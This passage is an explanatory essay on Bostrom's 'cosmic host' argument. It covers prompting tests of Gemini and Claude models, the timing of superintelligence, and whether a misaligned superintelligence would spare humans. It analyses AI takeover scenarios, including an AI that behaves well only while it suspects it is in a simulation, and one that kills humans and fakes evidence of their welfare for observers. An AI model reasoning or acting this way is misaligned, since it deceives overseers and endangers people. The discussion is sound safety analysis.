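Prudential reasons may also fade as an AI learns more. Bostrom notes that some of them depend on particular kinds of uncertainty, and he raises this as a worry about later generations of humans. The worry applies more strongly to a superintelligence. An AI that behaves well because it might be in a simulation will stop if it becomes sure that it isn't. Getting it to respect cosmic norms even then would require giving it moral motivation, which is alignment to the host, and this looks no easier than giving it human values.

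### Tests on language models

The project *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, which also produced the decision-theory results described earlier, tested how present-day AI systems respond to the idea of a host. It used six simulated delegates with different ethical outlooks, including a Kantian, a consequentialist and one who spoke for the cosmic host. The delegates amended a set of principles modeled on Anthropic's early published constitution for its Claude models, and a language model merged the amendments into constitutions for a superintelligence. One version assumed 10% credence in the host and another assumed 90%.

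The researchers then gave several models 30 dilemmas that language models had based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. Each model had to choose between putting human welfare first, reducing suffering and following the host's norms. It answered both without a constitution and with one in its prompt, usually three times each way.

With the 90% constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's side in 35% of cases, up 17 percentage points from 18%. With the 10% version, it moved 15 points away from the host. Claude Opus 4.6 moved only 3 points toward the host at 90%. The older Claude Opus 4.5 chose human welfare 18 points less often, but it chose reducing suffering 15 points more often and the host only 4 points more often (the figures are rounded). Each percentage is based on 90 answers (three runs of 30 dilemmas), so Gemini's shift toward the host is about 15 answers. The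 shift for Opus 4.6 is about three answers, which could easily be chance.

The researchers also tried a constitution that left out aliens, simulations and human welfare and kept only abstract reasoning about which policies similar agents should adopt. Gemini 3 Pro moved further with it, by 25 points, which suggests the model was responding to more than the cosmic vocabulary. But this version also lacked the 90% constitution's rule giving absolute priority to preventing severe suffering, and that rule had pushed several models away from the host's side in at least one dilemma.

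Newer models have since replaced all of these. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the immediate successor to Google's model, moved 12 points with the 90% constitution. The results are also weak evidence about superintelligence, because prompting a model with a document tests how it follows the document, not what goals it would have without one. A superintelligence would form its own view of how likely it is that a cosmic host exists.

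### Why the host may want superintelligence, and soon

A host that can't reach our region currently has little influence here, partly because humans are almost powerless beyond Earth's surface. A superintelligence could better work out what the norms are and do far more to carry them out. Bostrom concludes that the host may want us to build one, provided the host expects our region to be better with a superintelligence than without one.

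Bostrom argues that almost any host would welcome a superintelligence fully aligned to it, because the AI would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist. A superintelligence that was merely cooperative could still be a useful trading partner. But the shutdown argument applies only to an AI that is already aligned to the host. A quarrelsome one might be worse for the host than an empty region, and Bostrom doesn't estimate which kind we are likely to build.

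Bostrom then asks whether the host would mind a delay. The delay seems to matter little in itself, since a century is very short on an astronomical scale. It might matter more if the host cares about people alive now. Bostrom estimates that 1.4% of them, or around 60 million, die each year, though 60 million is about 0.7% of just over eight billion. Delay could even reduce a simulator's computing costs. If the simulation stops in a fixed year, a later superintelligence means less computation, but if it runs until superintelligence arrives, delay means more.

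Whether superintelligence gets built at all seems to matter most. Bostrom thinks most delays make it less likely, because in the meantime new weapons could destroy civilization, or AI censorship or lie detection could lock in one set of opinions forever. He admits that racing to build it could also start a war that permanently ends the chance of doing so.

Bostrom compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer about a year ahead of its rivals discovers how to build superintelligence and waits to double-check its safety mechanisms. In the other, anti-AI campaigners persuade world leaders to ban running any advanced model shortly before superintelligence becomes possible. The developer's pause tends to end by itself, since competitors will catch up. The ban might not, because opinion could harden and the agencies that enforce it could gain power. If the world has a 1% chance each year of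 permanently losing the opportunity to build superintelligence, a six-month delay adds about half a percentage point to that risk in both cases, but a 5% chance that the ban becomes permanent adds ten times as much.

Bostrom says only that, other things being equal, the host appears to disfavor delays that significantly raise the chance that superintelligence is never built. He finds it very unclear whether the host would prefer a superintelligence built earlier or one built later. More time might allow humans to solve alignment, but an earlier start might leave less spare computing power for a sudden leap in capability. If a delay adds little risk that superintelligence is never built, the host may prefer that we solve alignment first, as long as the resulting superintelligence is friendly enough to the host.

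Critics can still object that this settles a political question by appeal to unseen beings. A global moratorium would affect who bears the risks of AI and who gets to decide that, and no one can check what the host thinks of it. When researchers had two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 debate the draft, one made a version of this objection, calling the cosmic host a flight from politics, and the other, which had been told to be more sympathetic to Bostrom, soon gave in.

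The objection somewhat weakens the comparison of the two pauses. Bostrom treats hardening public opposition to AI as a danger, but people might oppose AI more because they have learned something. The host's preference could also be the opposite of what he suggests. If its norms include respect for boundaries, it might care whether the rest of humanity had agreed to one developer's plan. But Bostrom offers the host's likely preference as one consideration among others and does not claim to settle the policy question.

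Bostrom has since made a similar case without relying on the cosmic host. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, including simulations, aliens, theology and trade between superintelligences, because they are harder to handle, though he still thinks they are important. He cites the 2024 draft in a footnote. He considers only the interests of people alive now. Suppose they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 with it if they survive its launch. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching at once raises their life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

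*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* discusses the same two kinds of pause without relying on the cosmic host. A leading developer that uses its lead for safety checks is unlikely to stop AI for good, while a government moratorium, especially an international one, could become permanent. A reader who rejects the cosmic host can therefore still prefer the first kind of pause. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and in a note on the forum version he adds that the best timeline overall depends on important factors he has left out. His tentative advice is to move quickly toward the capability and be ready to pause briefly before full deployment. The cosmic host described in the 2024 draft might accept this too.

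## What cosmic norms would mean for the treatment of humans

In the 2024 draft, Bostrom does not assure readers that a superintelligence respecting cosmic norms would spare humans. A good cosmic citizen respects the preferences of the host, and humans are not part of it. Their safety would depend on what the norms require, which nobody knows.

A cosmic host could still protect us in three ways. It might care about us and want our superintelligence to treat us well. Its norms might protect weak beings in general. And a superintelligence that doesn't care about us might spare us because it expects other powerful beings to judge it by how it treated its makers.

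### A host that cares about humans

If the host cares about human welfare, as Bostrom thinks it may, a superintelligence that defers to it has a reason to treat humans well. But Bostrom points out in an appendix that if we live in a simulation, people's lives might well continue after they die in it. A simulator who planned to continue our lives could care about us and still not mind much if our superintelligence killed us.

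The host's concern would also extend to other beings on Earth. Bostrom mentions animals and digital minds, which run on computers, and guesses that the number and sophistication of digital minds may double about every year. A host that gave every mind equal weight might soon regard humans as a small part of what matters on Earth.

The host may also be indifferent to how humans are treated. Humans might matter about as much in dealings between superintelligences as animals do in dealings between countries. For most of history, people found honeybees useful, but kingdoms made treaties without considering them. Countries do sometimes quarrel about animals, as Australia and Japan have about whaling, but they still trade with each other.

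### Norms that protect the weak

In *Base Camp*, Bostrom says that powerful people have more influence than others on which norms a group adopts. He asks whether his account therefore comes too close to the view that "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must".

Bostrom answers that a group can still end up with norms that protect the weak. One elite faction may make a deal with ordinary people to get their help against another faction. Altruistic people may push for such norms. A norm may also apply more widely than its makers intended. For example, a group may adopt the rule "Help anyone in need!" and later meet many strangers it could easily help.

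Humans could hardly bargain with the host for protection. A faction bargains with ordinary people because they can fight or refuse to work, but humans have almost nothing to offer the host or withhold from it. Altruism is a better hope, since it doesn't require the weak to have anything to trade. But Bostrom suggests that human compassion may come from a nurturing instinct or from a wish to display good qualities, and a host made up of AIs might have neither.

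A vote on the norms would not help us much either. We would do badly if more powerful civilizations had more votes, and also under "one person one vote" if vastly more people live elsewhere in the cosmos. Bostrom says in *Base Camp* that our say "may be quite modest", and that we might have to rely on a cosmic welfare norm or on some generous entity that donates part of its own influence. Our safety would therefore have to come from how the norms require the weak to be treated.

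In *Base Camp*, Bostrom suggests making good cosmic citizenship one of the aims of alignment. He separately hopes the AI will "cherish its parents" and take care of us when we are old, so he evidently doesn't assume that good citizenship would include looking after us. He thinks even a little affection might help us a lot, which is plausible if human needs are tiny compared with a superintelligence's resources.

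An AI may not develop this affection unless someone builds it in. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, lists principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold and gives each a rough confidence level. Van Belle rates care for parents or creators low, because it seems to have evolved in human societies where old people passed on knowledge. One principle rated high is "recurprocity", the idea that an AI may treat lesser beings well in the hope that its own more powerful successor will treat it the same way.

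Van Belle offers the ratings to invite discussion and says no empirical evidence supports the list. The high rating for recurprocity seems too generous. If Bostrom was right in 2012 that an agent has reason to keep its goals unchanged, a superintelligence would try to build successors that share its goals, and then it would have little to fear from them. Van Belle is also highly confident that a superintelligence would put its own needs above ours.

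Bostrom's example of kindness to the weak is saving a bumblebee that strays into your house. He says one good reason to save it is to "play C with the great unknown". C stands for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. He doesn't think you must then multiply the value of a bee by the number of bees you could save and devote your life to them. A superintelligence that reasoned this way would help humans when it could do so easily. Bostrom hopes a modest amount of such concern would be enough for all lesser beings.

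### Resource-satiable goals and a host of misaligned AIs

A superintelligence's goal affects how easily it can be kind to humans. Bostrom illustrates resource-satiable goals with a choice between one galaxy for certain and a 1% chance of 100 galaxies. An AI whose success is proportional to its resources is indifferent, because both options have an expected value of one galaxy. Most humans would much rather have the certain galaxy. If one galaxy meets 99% of our goals and 100 galaxies meet all of them, the certain option is worth 0.99 to us and the gamble 0.01.

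An agent with a highly resource-satiable goal can give up 99 of its 100 galaxies and lose only 1% of what it wants, so others can secure its cooperation with few resources. Bostrom thinks the cosmic host may care more about how cooperative a new AI is than about its goals. He adds that giving a superintelligence a goal of this kind could be technically easier than aligning it fully with what humans want.

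An AI with a satiable goal might suit the cosmic host but still be unsafe for us. Even if it needs only one galaxy, it could start with ours and use up the Earth first, as the nearest supply of matter. Someone would still have to persuade it to leave us alone, although its satiable goal makes that easier.

In Appendix A3, Bostrom asks whether the host would want humans to solve alignment. If failed attempts at alignment tend to produce resource-hungry AIs with different, competing goals, the host may prefer that we succeed, because human values are easier to satisfy. That preference would be good for us even if nobody in the host cared about us.

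But if alignment failures nearly always produce the same goal, and most members of the host are AIs that began as such failures, those members may prefer that we fail at alignment too. For example, if they all wanted as many paperclips as possible, anywhere in the cosmos, a new paperclip maximizer on Earth would be their ally, and they would not care what it did to humans.

The result changes if the shared goal refers to whoever holds it. If every member of the host wants high reward for itself, another AI that wants high reward for itself would be of little use to them. Bostrom says the members may prefer a superintelligence that wants existing superintelligences to get high reward, which would not help humans either.

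A host of this kind would also weaken the moral case for deference, which rests partly on the host's supposed moral knowledge. If its members agree only because their makers all failed in the same way, their agreement is no evidence of moral insight. We might still have a prudential reason to please them, but it would be strange to call building an AI that kills us prudent.

### What has changed since 2014

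| | *Superintelligence* (2014) | The 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Final goals | Almost any goal is possible, and most give the AI a use for more resources | Goals may converge across civilizations, and designers might choose a resource-satiable one |
| Rivals | The first superintelligence may have none that can stop it | A cosmic host probably exists, but may be unable or unwilling to intervene here |
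| What self-interest recommends | Cooperate with humans while they are a threat, then take what they need | Respect cosmic norms if the host affects anything the AI cares about |
| Fate of humans | Extinction is a plausible default outcome | It depends on the norms, and on whether the AI follows them |

On a mostly correct reading of the change, Bostrom has kept instrumental convergence and dropped only the assumption that the AI answers to nobody. The AI in the 2024 draft can still seek survival and resources as means to almost any goal, but it may achieve more of its goals by showing restraint, as a company may earn more by obeying the law if the fines are high enough.

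The same reading explains why satiable goals matter more in the 2024 paper. In Bostrom's 2012 example, an AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips kept acquiring resources to recount its paperclips. If taking those resources carries even a small risk of punishment by the host, another recount may no longer be worth it.

But this reading needs two qualifications. First, if the host can't reach us, an AI that cares only about its own surroundings and is sure they are real still has nobody it must defer to, as in Bostrom's 2014 account. Second, Bostrom also gives moral reasons for respecting cosmic norms, and instrumental convergence neither supports nor undermines those reasons.

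Following the host's norms would not make an AI accountable to humans. According to the 2014 argument, a powerful AI will take what humans need unless it has a reason not to. Cosmic norms might provide that reason, but they might also require the AI to give humans' resources to someone stronger.

### Sparing humans to make a good impression

Some people hope that a misaligned AI would spare humans out of self-interest even if cosmic norms didn't cover them. An AI that expanded through space might eventually meet other civilizations, perhaps after hundreds of millions of years. Some of these civilizations might be run by AIs loyal to their makers, and they might attack the AI or refuse to trade with it if they learned that it had killed its creators. Killing humans is also irreversible, so an AI unsure what others will think has a reason to wait.

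The strength of this reason to spare humans depends on how the AI makes decisions. An AI that follows causal decision theory will spare us only if it expects doing so to cause some benefit, such as better treatment by a civilization that learns of it. Under evidential decision theory, sparing us could be favorable evidence about how similar AIs behave, but destroying us could also be favorable evidence about the AI's own prospects if it believes that ruthless AIs tend to survive.

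The argument may be strongest for an AI that follows functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were choosing for every agent that uses the same decision procedure. If such an AI spares its makers, similar AIs elsewhere will spare theirs. This gives it a reason to spare us only if it gains something from what those AIs do. A paperclip maximizer doesn't care whether distant aliens live, so it would gain only if AIs that spare their makers also treat one another better, or if someone rewards them for it.

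Even a small chance of a reward or penalty might be enough, because sparing us could cost so little. As an illustration, suppose that sparing humans costs an AI one part in 10 billion of its resources, and that killing them would bring a penalty of 1% of its resources with probability p. Sparing them is worthwhile if

p × 0.01 > 0.0000000001

which is true if p is more than one in 100 million. The same reasoning appears in *Alignment by default*, an online essay about AIs that may be in simulations. Since sparing us is so cheap, a very low probability of being in a simulation would be enough to make it worthwhile.

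How much an AI would lose by sparing humans is hard to estimate. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. He estimates that leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would lose the AI about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sunlight it could collect. With a 1% penalty, the break-even probability is about one in 22 million. But this gap would have to move with the Earth. If the AI instead left a fixed gap for the Earth's whole orbit, it would lose about 4 parts in 100,000 of the sunlight, and the break-even probability would rise to about 0.4%.

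Yudkowsky doesn't think an AI would spare us just because doing so would take few of its resources. He points out that Bernard Arnault won't send you $77 just because he has $170 billion, and $77 is about the same fraction of his wealth as the sunlight reaching Earth is of the Sun's output. This is fair, but it only shows that the AI needs some reason to spare us.

The more serious difficulty is that the AI might have equally good reasons to kill us, because some civilizations or simulators might reward ruthlessness. If q is the probability that sparing humans would bring a penalty of the same size, we have to replace p in the formula with p − q. An AI with no idea what strangers want might set p and q equal, and then even the slightest downside to sparing us would be a reason to kill us. If it thinks mercy is more likely than ruthlessness to please them, a difference of one in 100 million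 is enough to favor sparing us. The case for mercy therefore needs at least slight evidence about what powerful strangers want. One such piece of evidence could be that any civilization that solved alignment would presumably have an AI that is loyal to its makers.

Sparing us may also be a weak signal of an AI's character. If it takes almost no resources, a ruthless AI would do it too. Treating us generously would send a stronger signal, but it would take more resources and require a larger p. Distant observers might also find it hard to check whether humans were really doing well. If the AI could kill us and fake the evidence with fewer resources than it would need to keep us alive, observers would learn to ignore such evidence, and the AI would have no reason to provide it.

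Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author and colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggest that AIs might not need this kind of evidence. They might inspect each other's minds, or jointly build a third AI that both trust. An AI would then not need to spare anyone to prove that it keeps agreements. But an AI that meets a possibly stronger stranger may not want to expose its mind, because the stranger could find weaknesses in it. It could instead point to healthy, free humans as evidence of its restraint. This reply is reasonable for first meetings between unequal AIs, but it gets weaker if they find a safe way to inspect each other.

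### Whether anyone would pay for our survival

Soares argues that advanced AIs cooperate when it serves their goals, not out of friendliness. A paperclip maximizer, for example, cooperates to get more paperclips. Humans decide whether to build the AI, but this gives it a reason to treat them well in return only if they can tell beforehand whether it will, and would refuse to build it if it won't. People who understood an AI that well could probably build an aligned one instead. So someone else would have to give a misaligned AI a reason to keep humans alive.

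In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposes that humans who succeeded at alignment in other branches of reality simulate AIs that took over elsewhere, and reward those that left humans a planet. An AI that can't tell whether it is in such a simulation might then leave us the Earth. Matolcsi imagines a reward of about ten planets for each one saved. This resembles Bostrom's Hail Mary plan, with surviving humans in place of friendly aliens.

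In the comments, Lucius Bushnaq objects that the AI can run simulations too. Suppose humans have a one-in-a-million chance of winning and would run a billion simulations if they did, for an expected 1,000 simulations. An AI that is almost certain to win can plan to run 100,000 simulations in which nobody rewards mercy. Its younger self would then put the chance of being in a human simulation at about 1%. Matolcsi replies that the AI would also have to outbid humans, some of whom would give far more than one planet to save the Earth, while an AI that values all planets equally would not.

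Soares doubts that the simulations add anything, and he thinks a sensible AI would ignore an offer that amounted to a threat. Matolcsi says he is offering payment and does not want to threaten anyone. Soares's main objection is that the survivors might be too few to pay. If our civilization is badly unprepared, it may fail in nearly every branch that contains people like us. If the surviving branches have less than 2⁻⁷⁵ of the total weight, or about one part in 40 billion trillion, they could not buy a single star for the others even by spending their entire universe.

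The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replies that the odds can't be that lopsided if the branches split decades ago, because chance events at that time determined who was born. If the birth of one useful researcher lowers the risk of disaster by even one in 10 billion, a few random events can change the outcome far more often than Soares's figure implies. Soares agrees that the answer depends heavily on how long ago the branches split. Greenblatt admits that odds of one in 10 billion would still make the trade difficult.

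The resources offered to an AI for sparing humans could also come from aliens who contribute to a kind of insurance pool for species that build misaligned AIs. Soares expects the required contributions to be high because so many species would fail. Greenblatt guesses that a hundred-millionth of an AI's expected resources would be enough to keep it from killing humans, and that evolved beings may control about half of all resources. After a long private discussion with Matolcsi, Soares conceded that powerful simulators could make such an offer credible, for example by finding a nearby species about to launch a misaligned AI and basing their simulation on it.

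The concession makes the trade possible in principle, but someone must still be willing to make it. The computer scientist Wei Dai doubts that even surviving humans would be, because a promise made now can't bind them and, once they are safe, they may prefer to use ten planets for something else. Matolcsi thinks they would honor a promise that took only a hundred-millionth of their wealth. Dai replies that this may seem a larger sacrifice to people whose goals can always absorb more resources. Here too, our chances are better if those who hold power have goals that limited resources can satisfy.

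Even if the bargain worked, humans might gain very little from it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that humans may survive because AIs care slightly about their welfare, yet keep only a tiny share of the resources of the cosmos. The takeover itself could also be deadly. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* guesses that killing all humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, but still puts the chance that a takeover kills billions at around 50%, partly because rapid industrial growth could wreck our habitat. An AI that wanted only to keep its options open could also scan our brains, kill us, and store the scans in case it ever met someone willing to trade for them.
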